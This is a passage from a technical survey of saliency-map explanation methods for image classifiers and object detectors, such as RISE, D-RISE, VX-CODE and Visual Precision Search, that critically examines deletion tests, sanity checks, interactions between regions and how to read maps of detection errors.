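| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| ResNet18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.68 |

ViT-Tiny drops from a clear first place to third when the fill changes. Zeros are a natural fill for removing a defect from these wafer maps because the background value is zero, while blur may leave traces of a small defect. Photographs have no such natural value for "nothing there", so a ranking of methods that holds for only one fill is not much use for them.

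Comparing two methods on the same detector only partly answers the objection. Both are tested on altered images, but following one map may remove a compact block and following the other a few thousand scattered dots, and a detector can react very differently to the two patterns. Retraining on images with holes would change the detector under test.

Two control orders are more practical. The first deletes blocks about as large as the mask's cells in random order, which shows how fast the score falls from damage alone. The second deletes outwards from the centre of the target box, so it uses the detector's output but no saliency map. If a D-RISE map does no better than the second control, the deletion test gives no evidence that the map adds anything to the box. If a map beats both controls with a black fill and again with a blurred one, its result is hard to explain as an effect of the unnatural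 images that deletion creates. The controls need little computation, since a deletion curve with 100 steps takes 100 runs of the detector and the map itself took thousands.

### Tests that share the method's assumptions

The deletion test sets pixels to zero and measures the class probability, just as RISE does. The detector version of the test also uses D-RISE's own similarity score. Both methods therefore have an advantage, because the test measures the same quantity that they average over blacked-out images to make their maps. The tests that favoured BODEM by tracking only the IoU of boxes had the same defect.

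The wafer experiments are consistent with this suspicion but do not confirm it. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing*, each of the four networks had its own explanation method, so the differences in the table could come from the networks or from the methods. To separate the two, the study applied one black-box method, RISE, to all four networks as a control. With a fill of zeros, RISE scored between 0.09 and 0.13 on every network, so most of the differences came from the explanation methods. RISE also beat every architecture-specific method, but the study does not give its scores with a blurred fill, so part of its lead may be due to the shared fill.

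RISE's advantage disappeared on a second dataset, MVTec AD, where the networks had to classify photographs of manufactured products as good or defective. On 200 images of defective products, Grad-CAM had lower, and therefore better, deletion scores than RISE with three of the four networks: 0.41 against 0.89 with ResNet18, 0.51 against 0.71 with Swin-Tiny, and 0.67 against 0.94 with DenseNet121. RISE did better only with ViT-Tiny, scoring 0.66 against Grad-CAM's 0.77. Evidently, a method can use the same fill and score as the deletion test and still do poorly on it.

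A deletion score of 0.94 means that DenseNet121 kept classifying the product as defective when nearly all of the image was gone. The holes themselves may have looked like defects. That can't be the whole explanation, since deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order lowered the score considerably on the same images, but it is a reason to examine the curves as well as the areas under them. The insertion scores don't establish which method is more faithful either, because with ResNet18, RISE did better than Grad-CAM on insertion, at 0.91 against 0.85, and much worse on deletion.

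The same experiment provides evidence against judging maps by location. ViT-Tiny's attention maps overlapped the true defects more than any other maps, with an IoU of 0.24, yet they had the worst deletion score of the four architecture-specific pairings. All these results come from one training run per network.

Changing what the method and the test have in common reduces the circularity. If the method masked regions with black, the deletion test can use blur or generated content instead. If the method used the similarity score, the test can track the detector's confidence for boxes near the target, as D-Deletion does. A comparison with a method that explains only the class should include a curve for the class score alone.

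### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether a saliency map depends on the model at all. An edge detector highlights sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network, yet its output closely resembles some published saliency maps. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted can easily assume the model relied on that outline to label the image "bird".

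The main test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a trained network's weights with random values layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until no learned weights remain. It compares the map after each step with the original. Another version randomises a single layer each time and leaves the others as trained. A separate test shuffles the training labels, trains a network until it has memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that stays the same in these tests can't help anyone find faults in a model.

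Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies its map by Grad-CAM's. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the correlation with the original map, with signs included, had fallen to about zero. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that looking at the maps is not enough to tell a trained network from a random one.

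Petsiuk and colleagues ran the weight-randomization test on D-RISE and state that the maps became unintelligible, but they give no measurements. This result is nearly inevitable because D-RISE uses only the detector's outputs. With random weights, the detector's boxes would match the target only by chance, so the mask weights would contain no pattern. For a black-box method, the test mostly checks whether the code works. It is more informative when the masks are made of superpixels, because random detector weights would give each superpixel a random value, and the map could still trace the outlines of objects in the image.

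Weight tests of gradient methods gave different results on detectors than on classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a noise-averaged version of each to three detectors. It gave higher scores to maps that changed more visibly when the weights were randomized. All four methods scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0 and 5 with SSD. With Faster R-CNN, both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5. The paper concludes that the result depends more on the model than on the explanation method.

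Their observation that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units partly explains this. Guided Backpropagation differs from plain gradients only at those units, which output zero for any negative input. On EfficientDet-D0, Guided Backpropagation, which failed on classifiers, is therefore identical to plain gradients, which passed. On Faster R-CNN, the maps showed a checkerboard pattern that remained after randomisation.

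The evidence is thin, since it comes from visual judgements of 15 detections, and the conclusions are inconsistent. Padmanabhan and colleagues write both that all the methods passed the weight test and that Faster R-CNN failed it. They did not test D-RISE, which has no backward pass that could produce a checkerboard. They also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who ran sanity checks on faithfulness metrics and found them unreliable too.

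Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result of comparing a trained network's maps with a random network's depends on the images. Most ImageNet pictures show one object in the middle, and a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A random network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to. Its map then agrees with the trained network's, but both maps could be right, so the agreement doesn't show that the method ignores the model.

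To test this, Yona and Greenfeld put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for a random network. Guided Backpropagation had failed the original check but passed this one, as did plain gradients, so the new check no longer distinguished between the two methods. Yona and Greenfeld warn that passing may be too weak a requirement to help in choosing a method.

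A saliency method can be tested on images that combine two pictures when the label depends on only one of them, because the correct map is then known. Planting a marker in a detector's training images serves the same purpose.

A similar check for detectors requires no retraining or random weights. If a photograph contains two people some distance apart, their maps should highlight different regions. Grad-CAM's maps for YOLOv3 would fail this check because they highlighted all objects of similar classes. With D-RISE, the check needs no extra runs of the detector.

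### Asking people which map is better

Petsiuk and colleagues also tested their maps on people. They made D-RISE maps for YOLOv3 and the smaller YOLOv3-Tiny. YOLOv3 has a mean average precision (the usual measure of a detector's accuracy) of 55.3 percent, compared with 33.1 percent for YOLOv3-Tiny. They chose 242 objects that both detectors had found correctly, so that participants could not tell from the detections which detector was stronger. For each object, participants saw both maps, labeled "Robot 1" and "Robot 2" in random order, and rated on a five-point scale which was the more reasonable explanation.

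The participants were 32 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and each object received five answers. They preferred the stronger detector's map in 50.2 percent of cases, the weaker one's in 27.4 percent, and neither in 22.4 percent. Petsiuk and colleagues describe these as percentages of users, but the figures are consistent with shares of the 1,210 answers, not of 32 people. Each person gave about 38 answers on average, so the answers are not independent and the result is less certain than if 1,210 people had each answered once.

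The study is reasonable evidence that D-RISE maps differ between a strong detector and a weak one in a way that people notice. It can't show that D-RISE is better than another method, because D-RISE made both maps in every pair. It also can't show that the maps are faithful, because the participants didn't know what either detector relied on. They could only judge whether a map matched their own idea of how to recognise the object.

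That standard favours the wrong map whenever a detector relies on something unexpected. If a detector finds cows by the grass around them, a faithful map highlights the grass, but many people would choose an unfaithful map that highlights the cow. Adebayo and colleagues' edge detector would probably do well in such a study too.

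## When evidence counts only in combination

A saliency map holds one number per region, so even a faithful map leaves out how regions work together. The smallest example has two regions, A and B, and a score of either 0 or 1:

| Visible regions | Score if the detector needs both | Score if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

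With a keep probability of 0.5, a detector that needs both regions, A and B, has an average score of 0.5 when A is visible and 0 when A is hidden. If either region is enough, the averages are 1 and 0.5. The difference is 0.5 in both cases, and B's values equal A's, so the centred maps are identical. However, hiding only A ends the detection if the detector needs both regions and changes nothing if either is enough.

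The missing information is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects:

$$I(A,B) = f(AB) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\varnothing)$$

$f(AB)$ is the score with both regions visible, and $f(\varnothing)$ is the score with both hidden. The interaction is +1 if the detector needs both regions and −1 if either is enough. If each region adds 0.5 regardless of the other, the interaction is zero, but the visible-minus-hidden difference is still 0.5.

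A second run with a different keep probability can reveal the interaction. With two regions, the difference for A is

$$V - H = f(A) - f(\varnothing) + p\,I(A,B)$$

Raising $p$ from 0.25 to 0.75 raises A's difference from 0.25 to 0.75 if the detector needs both regions, and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.25 if either is enough. With many regions, the change combines A's interactions with all the others, so it doesn't show which ones are responsible.

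### Context that helps only with part of the object

Context often does nothing on its own. Suppose a detector's score for a cow depends on the head, the body and the surrounding field:

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| none, or field only | 0 |
| body, with or without field | 0.1 |
| head only | 0.4 |
| head and body | 0.7 |
| head and field | 0.8 |
| all three | 0.9 |

The field doubles the score when only the cow's head is visible, adds 0.2 when the whole cow is visible, and adds nothing when the head is hidden. At $p = 0.5$, the average score is higher when a part is visible than when it is hidden, by 0.65 for the head and 0.15 each for the body and the field. The body and the field therefore look equally important, although the body always adds at least 0.1 and the field adds to the score only when the head is visible.

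The interaction between two parts of an image depends on which other parts are visible. The interaction between head and field is 0.4 with the body hidden and 0.2 with the body visible, so a reported interaction means little without a description of what else was visible.

If a D-RISE run saved its masks and weights, one can estimate the average interaction between two marked regions without further runs. One sorts the masks into four groups, according to which of the two regions they show, and combines the four average weights using the formula above. With 5,000 masks at $p = 0.5$, each group has about 1,250. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.011. However, a 16 by 16 grid has 32,640 pairs of cells, and noise alone would give the most extreme pair an interaction of nearly 0.05. It is safer to choose the pair before looking at the results, or to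 confirm it with new masks.

### Shapley values and negative contributions

For region $i$ among $n$ regions, the Shapley value, its average contribution over all the orders in which the regions could become visible, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ that doesn't contain $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ come before $i$. In the cow example, the field contributes 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 in the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 0.13. The body also gets 0.13, and the head gets 0.63. These values add up to 0.9, the score for the full image, but the body and field are still tied, and each region still gets only a single number, averaged over orders.

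Computing the Shapley value exactly takes a number of detector runs that grows exponentially with the number of regions. The value equals the difference in mean score between masks that show a region and masks that hide it, averaged over all keep probabilities from 0 to 1. *BSED* estimates this average from four probabilities, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and divides each patch's value among its pixels. With a single probability, *BSED* ranks the pixels as D-RISE does if both use the same masks and score.

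In the two-region example, the four differences for A are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 if the detector needs both regions, and 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 if either is enough. The average is 0.5 in both cases. The four maps are therefore more useful kept separate, because averaging them discards the evidence of interaction.

On a tenth of the COCO validation images, with the detector YOLOv5s, *BSED* reports an insertion score of 0.667, against 0.636 for D-RISE. The deletion scores were almost equal, at 0.034 and 0.035. One example map took 174 seconds on a V100 card, compared with 47 for D-RISE. BSED draws 6,000 masks at each of four probabilities, or 24,000 in all, and the times suggest that D-RISE used about a quarter as many. With one probability, BSED's insertion score was 0.642. Some of the rise to 0.667 may come from the extra masks reducing noise rather than from the wider range of probabilities.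 Exact Shapley values would add up to the full-image score, but BSED's total differed from it by an average of 0.18 with four probabilities and 0.51 with one.

A negative contribution, where showing a region lowers the score, is different from a negative interaction. When either of two regions is enough on its own, their interaction is −1, but both contributions are positive. *BSED* gives an example in which YOLOv5s missed a person. In the map for the missing detection, the background had negative values, and the detector found the person after the researchers masked some of the most negative pixels. This confirms the map's prediction more directly than a deletion score would, but black patches can also change a detection by themselves. Masking the same number of random pixels would separate the two effects. The paper presents negative values as an advantage over existing methods, but a centred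 D-RISE map has them too.

### Searching for a set of patches: VX-CODE

A search can look for regions that work well together, which are not necessarily those with the highest individual values. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) illustrates the difference with a game in which each player holds a number and a group scores the sum of its distinct numbers. If the numbers are 8, 8 and 3, the players' Shapley values are 4, 4 and 3. The two players with the highest values score only 8 together, because they hold the same number, while a player with an 8 and the player with the 3 score 11.

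Sumiyasu and colleagues used a search to select patches from ImageNet photographs that their classifier had labelled correctly. With 4 percent of the patches visible, the classifier's accuracy was 90 percent when they selected patches with this search and 25 percent when they used Shapley values.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, extended the search to detectors and called it VX-CODE. Its insertion version has four steps:

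1. Divide the image into a grid of 8 by 8, 16 by 16 or 24 by 24 patches, with finer grids for smaller boxes.
2. Start with every patch hidden. Try each group of $r$ patches and compute D-RISE's similarity score without the objectness factor.
3. Keep the group with the highest score visible.
4. Try each group of $r$ remaining patches together with those already visible, keep the best one, and repeat until the whole image is visible.

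The deletion version starts from the full image and hides the group whose removal lowers the score most. Each version produces an order of patches and a curve of scores. VX-CODE converts these into a heat map that gives the patches chosen earliest the highest values.

The two cases that look the same in a D-RISE map give different curves. As A and B are revealed one after the other, the score goes from 0 to 0 to 1 if the detector needs both, and from 0 to 1 to 1 if either is enough. But with $r = 1$, the insertion search can miss a pair the detector needs together, because neither patch raises the score alone. The deletion search can miss a pair of interchangeable patches, because hiding only one doesn't change the score. Searching with $r = 2$ finds both kinds of pair. In one photograph of a mug, the search missed the rim and handle in its early steps with $r = 1$ but found them sooner with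 $r = 2$ or 3.

In the cow example, with each region as one patch, insertion adds the head first, then the field, and the body last, because the head and field together score 0.8 while the head and body score 0.7. Deletion also starts with the head, and removing it leaves a score of 0.1. Removing the body next lowers the score to zero, whereas removing the field leaves it at 0.1, so the field comes last.

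The same thing happens in photographs. Yamauchi and colleagues show an example in which insertion picks out a surfboard and the surrounding sea, while deletion picks out only the board. Once part of the board is visible, more of it may repeat evidence the detector already has, while a patch of sea can add new evidence. Deletion starts from the full image, where removing the object is usually the quickest way to end the detection.

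The sea's high value in the insertion map shows that it helps the detector when little else is visible, but hiding the sea in the original photograph might still have no effect.

When the box covers 20 percent of the image or less, VX-CODE also ignores patches whose centres lie more than a seventh of the image's width or height beyond the box. This saves many runs, but the search cannot find context far from the object.

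### Results and cost

Yamauchi and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 detections for each combination of detector and dataset. PASCAL VOC is an older collection of photographs with 20 object classes. Each cell gives the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better).

| Method | COCO, DETR | COCO, Faster R-CNN | VOC, DETR | VOC, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
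| Grad-CAM++ | .794 / .154 | .860 / .166 | .766 / .185 | .823 / .188 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | .871 / .114 | .900 / .126 | .813 / .166 | .890 / .140 |
| D-RISE | .839 / .149 | .867 / .152 | .704 / .181 | .783 / .206 |
| VX-CODE, $r = 1$ | .904 / .053 | .912 / .072 | .841 / .073 | .827 / .067 |
| VX-CODE, $r = 3$ | .909 / .052 | .922 / .067 | .838 / .067 | .850 / .063 |

Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM, and SSGrad-CAM++ adapts it to single detections. Both need access to the model's internals. On PASCAL VOC, D-RISE scores lower on insertion than even Grad-CAM++ with both detectors, so its good results on COCO don't hold on every dataset. D-RISE used 5,000 masks and a 16 by 16 grid for every object, while VX-CODE adjusted its patches to the box size, so tuning D-RISE might have narrowed the gap.

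VX-CODE already has most of its lead at $r = 1$. Testing larger groups adds little on average and takes far more computation. With 256 patches, the first step at $r = 2$ alone involves testing 32,640 pairs. Two shortcuts reduce the work. One ranks the patches individually and combines only the best 30, which leaves 435 pairs. The other tests pairs only until the search has placed a tenth of the patches. On 50 DETR detections, the average time with $r = 2$ was 768 seconds without the shortcuts and 96 seconds with both, and the insertion and deletion scores hardly changed.

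These times are per detection, on an RTX A6000 card. Ten detections in one image would take between 16 minutes and about two hours. Unlike D-RISE, VX-CODE can't share runs between detections, because its choices at each step depend on the target.

### A search that optimises its own test

The insertion test measures how fast the score rises as patches appear, and VX-CODE chooses each patch to make that same score rise as fast as possible. Yamauchi and colleagues define the ideal order as the one that maximises the sum of the scores after every step. Dividing that sum by the number of steps gives the area under the insertion curve, apart from the treatment of the endpoints. The greedy search approximates this ideal order. VX-CODE also uses its insertion order for the insertion test and its deletion order for the deletion test, whereas D-RISE is evaluated on both with one map.

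Yamauchi and colleagues answer in their appendix that researchers have long used these tests, that the tests allow fair comparison, and that good results on them are consistent with convincing explanations. They also cite the pointing game, where 95 to 97 percent of VX-CODE's maps peaked inside the box, compared with 89 percent of D-RISE's, and examples that include a deliberately biased detector. Long use makes results comparable but doesn't remove the advantage of optimising the test directly. The pointing game measures only location, as they acknowledge.

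The curves are still informative about the detector. For one banana, DETR reached a score of 0.91 with four visible patches, while Faster R-CNN took 14 patches to reach 0.94. Anyone can verify this by running the detectors on those patches. However, the scores cannot establish that VX-CODE describes the detector's use of the complete photograph better than D-RISE does.

Yamauchi and colleagues also measured interactions directly, using the four-term formula on an otherwise empty image. Among the five highest-ranked patches in each of 300 DETR detections, the average pairwise interaction was 0.051 for VX-CODE and 0.031 for D-RISE. VX-CODE's patches interact more, but both averages are small compared with 1, the value for two regions that are useless separately and sufficient together. Larger groups of patches may interact more strongly, but this measurement covers only pairs.

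### Visual Precision Search

In *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) designed a similar search for models that combine images and text, such as Grounding DINO and Florence-2. Grounding DINO finds objects that match a written description, and Florence-2 writes out labels and coordinates as text, without confidence scores.

Visual Precision Search divides the image into about 100 superpixels and adds them one at a time to a selected set $S$. It chooses the superpixel that most increases

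$$F(S) = g(S) + 1 - g(V \setminus S)$$

$V$ is the set of all superpixels, and $g$ is the highest IoU times class score among the boxes the model returns. For Florence-2, $g$ is the IoU alone. The term $g(S)$ is high when the selection $S$ is enough for detection, and $1 - g(V \setminus S)$ is high when removing $S$ prevents detection. A single order therefore has to meet both criteria. In the cow example, once the search has chosen the head, adding either the field or the body gives a total of 1.7.

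Chen and colleagues prove that the greedy search reaches at least about 63 percent of the best possible $F$ if regions have diminishing returns, meaning that a region's contribution to $F$ never increases as the selection grows. Cooperation between regions can violate this condition, so the guarantee can fail for the kind of evidence that motivates the search. The cow's head, for example, raises $F$ by 1.2 when the selection is empty but by 1.4 when it already contains the field.

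On correctly detected COCO objects, the insertion score for Grounding DINO was 0.546, against 0.441 for D-RISE, and the deletion scores were 0.038 and 0.040. For Florence-2, insertion was 0.776 against 0.748, and deletion was 0.048 against 0.097. An experiment on Grounding DINO shows how closely these results follow from what the search optimises:

| Terms in the search | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
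| $g(S)$ only | 0.537 | 0.080 |
| $1 - g(V \setminus S)$ only | 0.363 | 0.038 |
| both | 0.546 | 0.038 |

Each term mainly improves the test that measures the same quantity. When Chen and colleagues discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.35, the insertion score fell from 0.546 to 0.486. When they removed confidence from the search, it fell to 0.373. Both results support using low-confidence boxes together with a score that accounts for their confidence.

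For 100 superpixels, the search considers 5,050 selections. It runs the detector twice for each, once with the selection visible and once with it hidden, so explaining a single detection takes roughly 10,000 runs. Chen and colleagues list this number of runs as a limitation, along with superpixels that mix helpful and harmful content.

Yamauchi and colleagues compared VX-CODE at $r = 1$ with Visual Precision Search on 500 COCO detections. With DETR, Visual Precision Search was slightly better on insertion (0.908 against 0.900), and VX-CODE was better on deletion (0.058 against 0.088). VX-CODE did better on both metrics with Faster R-CNN, and also on 100 Grounding DINO detections. Its separate orders for insertion and deletion help it here too, particularly because Visual Precision Search has to compromise between the two. The near-equal insertion scores with DETR suggest that the two searches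 differ little when they optimize the same objective.

### When D-RISE is enough

Plain D-RISE is enough to find which regions matter, including regions far from the object. At $p = 0.5$, it gives both regions in the opening example a clear value, whether the detector needs both or can detect the object from either one. It is also the practical choice for an image with many detections.

If it is unclear from the map how two regions combine, such as whether a tap supports a basin as evidence or replaces it, four masked images are enough to find out: one with both regions visible, one with each region alone, and one with neither. Repeating the four with the rest of the image hidden shows whether the result depends on the surroundings. Three regions require eight images, but ten require 1,024. A search such as VX-CODE is worth the extra computation when there are that many candidate regions,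 or when the D-RISE map doesn't suggest any.

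## Reading maps of detections, errors and whole classes

Colour outside the target box in a D-RISE map, which people often look for as a sign that the detector uses context, can also appear when the detector uses none. It takes a few measurements to tell the two cases apart.

### A reading procedure

1. Centre the map by subtracting the mean mask weight, and give zero a fixed colour.
2. Draw the target box on the map, and a larger box two mask cells further out on every side.
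3. Note the highest value inside the target box and the highest value outside the larger one, and find both places in the photograph.
4. Make a second map with new masks and read its values at the same two places.

The second map is necessary because the highest of many noisy values is high partly by chance. With 5,000 masks, a keep probability of 0.5 and weights with a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise in a centred map is about 0.003. On a 16 by 16 grid, about 200 cells may lie outside the larger box. Even if none of them matters, the highest will typically reach about 0.008. The second map has independent noise, so a peak that came from noise in the first will probably not appear in it.

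Suppose the map for a boat peaks at 0.12 on the hull and at 0.05 on a jetty outside the larger box, and the second map gives 0.12 and 0.045 at those places. The jetty then affects the score. At a keep probability of 0.5, a centred value is half the change in average score, so showing the jetty raises the average score by about 0.09 and showing the hull raises it by 0.24. If another boat is at the jetty, the reader should also check whether its box supplied the best matches.

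Many papers instead report the share of the map's total saliency that lies inside or outside the box. That share is easy to compute, but it can make a detector appear to rely heavily on context when it uses none.

### An offset that looks like context

In the earlier example, the box fills 10 percent of the image, and the raw values are 0.7 inside it and 0.4 everywhere else. Centring reduces the share of the map's total that lies outside the box from 84 percent to zero.

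Published figures resemble this example. For 1,000 DETR detections on COCO, Yamauchi and colleagues found that 88.9 percent of D-RISE maps peaked inside the box, although only 13.0 percent of the maps' total saliency lay there. Truong and colleagues report that the share inside the box was 27 percent for medium-sized objects and 56 percent for large ones. A flat map would also have a larger share inside a larger box, so these numbers are poor evidence that the detectors used context.

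Rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1 does not remove the offset, because it subtracts the lowest value instead of the mean weight. If noise lowers one pixel to 0.35 in the example, subtracting that value leaves an average of 0.05 outside the box, and 56 percent of the total is still outside. Even with correct centring, noise of 0.02 would put about 19 percent of the total outside the box when only positive values are counted, so the procedure compares peaks.

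*TriggerNet* (2025) describes a system that detects red palm mites on plants and uses saliency maps to screen images automatically. If RISE consistently highlights the background of an image, the system flags it as "saliency drift". The idea is useful, but the published formula has no centring step, so an offset or stretched noise could trigger the flag.

### Blur that looks like context

Suppose the saliency is uniform over a box 100 pixels wide and high, and spreads 20 pixels past it on every side. The coloured square is then 140 pixels wide and covers 19,600 pixels, 49 percent of which lie outside the box. Centring doesn't help here, because masks that hide the object's edge also hide the background beside it.

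The same 20-pixel spread puts 75 percent of the colour outside a 40-pixel box but only 22 percent outside a 300-pixel one. The blur can reach 85 pixels with a 16 by 16 grid on a 640-pixel image, so the procedure uses a margin of two cells. But this margin also excludes real context close to the object, such as a tap just above a sink. Finding that context requires smaller cells in a window around the object.

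Results from methods that don't average over masks need similar caution. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, searched COCO photographs for a minimal set of pixels that is enough for a detection when everything else is masked. The set extended outside the predicted box in about 62 percent of cases for YOLO, 63 percent for RT-DETR (a transformer detector) and 75 percent for Faster R-CNN. However, a case counts even if only one pixel is outside the box. The percentages therefore don't distinguish between a distant object that the detector uses as a cue and a thin strip of background along the object's edge, which is natural evidence for where the box should end.

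### Missed objects

To explain a missed object, D-RISE needs the box and label that a person would have given it. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph in which the detector missed a backpack. The map for "backpack" still highlights the straps, so they conclude that the detector treats straps as evidence for a backpack and that the failure probably happened later, for example in NMS. A map that highlighted nothing relevant would have suggested that the detector had never learned the necessary features.

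Truong and colleagues describe a similar case, a bench that YOLOX missed although their map highlights it. Their explanation is that the bench's features may have been too weak to affect the final decision. The two maps look alike, and neither can show whether the evidence was weak or a later step deleted a good box. The proposals for the unmasked image usually can:

| Proposals at the object's position | Probable reason for the miss |
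|---|---|
| Right label, confidence above the cutoff | NMS deleted the box in favour of another one |
| Right label, confidence below the cutoff | The evidence was too weak |
| Only boxes with another label | The detector confused two classes |
| None | The detector did not respond to the object |

A map may also be blank because the object is smaller than a mask cell or because the software returns only the final detections. Rescaling can make a blank map look as colourful as any other, so it helps to check the range of the weights first.

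People may not know that a detector has missed something, and then there is no target to explain. In *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with a detector for nodules in ultrasound images. When it found nothing, they counted how many of its first-stage boxes covered each pixel. The boxes clustered around the border of the image, which they took to mean that the detector was not concentrating on any part of the interior.

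This count needs access to the detector's first stage, so it is not a black-box method. It also seems to help little in finding missed nodules, because Nguyen and colleagues describe the same pattern for images with a missed nodule and images with no nodule. When the detector finds nothing, D-RISE could still have used the nodules that doctors had marked in the dataset as its targets, although Nguyen and colleagues write that only their own methods apply in that case.

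### Badly placed boxes and difference maps

When a detector finds an object but draws the box badly, the saliency map for the predicted box can be compared with the map for the correct one. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, the predicted box around an umbrella was too long. They normalised both maps and subtracted the correct box's map from the predicted box's map. In the resulting map, red marks regions that mattered too much and blue marks regions that mattered too little. The handle stood out in red, and they concluded that it had made the box too long.

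A small calculation shows why the subtraction helps. Suppose the detector draws the long box when the canopy and handle are both visible, and the correct box when only the canopy is. Let the two boxes have an IoU of 0.6 and a perfect match have a weight of 0.9.

| Visible parts | Weight for the predicted box | Weight for the correct box |
|---|---|---|
| Canopy and handle | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Canopy only | 0.54 | 0.90 |
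| Handle only, or neither | 0 | 0 |

At a keep probability of 0.5, showing the canopy raises the average weight by 0.72 for both boxes. Showing the handle raises it by 0.18 for the predicted box and lowers it by 0.18 for the correct one. The difference between the two boxes is therefore zero for the canopy and 0.36 for the handle. On the predicted box's own map, the handle would have looked minor, with a quarter of the canopy's effect.

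Normalising the maps before subtracting them can spoil this result. If each map is first stretched to run from 0 to 1, the background gets 0 on the predicted box's map but 0.2 on the correct box's map, where the handle is the lowest point. Subtraction then gives the background −0.2, which would appear in blue as something the detector should have used more, although it affects neither box. It is safer to subtract the two weights for each mask and make one centred map from the differences. This takes no extra masks, because both boxes can use the same detector runs.

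Some poor boxes have no visible cause. Truong and colleagues show a dining table for which the map covers the tabletop but not the legs, and they attribute the poor box to the missing legs. In this case, a difference map should be blue on the legs if more weight on them would have favoured the correct box.

Yamauchi and colleagues give an example where the detected box around a bicycle also includes part of its rider. Their search method, VX-CODE, selected patches on the rider, including the face and legs, while the D-RISE map was noisy. In another example, a box around a person includes a chair, and VX-CODE selected both the person and a towel covering the chair. It helps to draw both the detected box and the correct box on such maps, because a rider inside the stretched box looks like part of the detected object but is context for the correct bicycle box.

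### Wrong labels

When the detector assigns a wrong label, the two targets have the same box but different classes. The difference map shows which regions favour one label over the other. Regions that support both equally cancel out, so the two separate maps are worth checking as well.

Petsiuk and colleagues used such maps for a television that the detector had labelled "microwave", and they give two different explanations of the error. In the main text, they attribute it to the television's surroundings. In the caption to the same images, they say the detector confused the television's panel with that of a microwave. The first explanation means that the detector relied too much on context, and the second that the object itself misled it. Fixing the first problem would require training images of televisions in more varied rooms, while fixing the second would require more examples of similar-looking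 panels.

The masked images used to separate a tap from a basin can also help explain why a detector labels a television "microwave". If it still outputs "microwave" when only the television is visible, the object alone is enough to cause the error. If the label changes to "TV", the surroundings were probably responsible, although repeating the test with another fill would be wise.

Researchers mostly attribute the other published cases to the surroundings. Truong and colleagues say a detector labelled a bed "couch" because it was biased towards the context outside the bed. They also show a detected "bench" that is missing from the annotations. Its map is strongest on the ground, not on the wooden planks in the picture. The ground may have triggered a false detection, but COCO's annotators could also have overlooked a bench, and the map can't show which happened.

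Yamauchi and colleagues show a dog under an open sky that the detector labelled "bird". VX-CODE selected patches of sky, and they suggest that the detector learned to associate sky with birds from its training photographs. In a similar case, a horse labelled "bird", VX-CODE selected the horse's body and a tree outside the box. Both explanations are plausible, but they depend on a person looking at the selected patches and supplying a reason. A simple first check would be to count how often sky appears in the training images of birds compared with those of dogs.

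They also compared explanation methods on 200 detections of each error type, using DETR on COCO. Each cell gives the insertion score, where higher is better, and then the deletion score, where lower is better:

| Method | Wrong label | Badly placed box |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | .627 / .256 | .759 / .133 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | .647 / .220 | .766 / .120 |
| VX-CODE, one patch at a time | .707 / .177 | .780 / .079 |
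| VX-CODE, three patches at a time | .738 / .168 | .787 / .078 |

D-RISE scored .839 on insertion for ordinary detections with the same detector and dataset, so wrong labels appear to be harder to explain. Choosing three patches at a time added .031 to VX-CODE's insertion score on wrong labels, but only .005 on ordinary detections. Perhaps wrong labels depend more on combinations of evidence, though a lower score also leaves more room for improvement. VX-CODE still has an advantage because it optimises the scores it is tested on. A good score means only that the selected patches quickly restore the wrong detection, which doesn't confirm an explanation involving birds and sky.

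### Averages over a whole class

A single map may reflect a peculiarity of one photograph. To find habits that a detector shows across many images, Petsiuk and colleagues averaged the maps for each COCO class:

1. Make a map for every detection of the class.
2. Crop the map and the photograph around the box, including some of the surroundings.
3. Normalise the map, and rescale both crops so that the box has the average size for the class.
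4. Average all the maps pixel by pixel, and do the same with the photographs.

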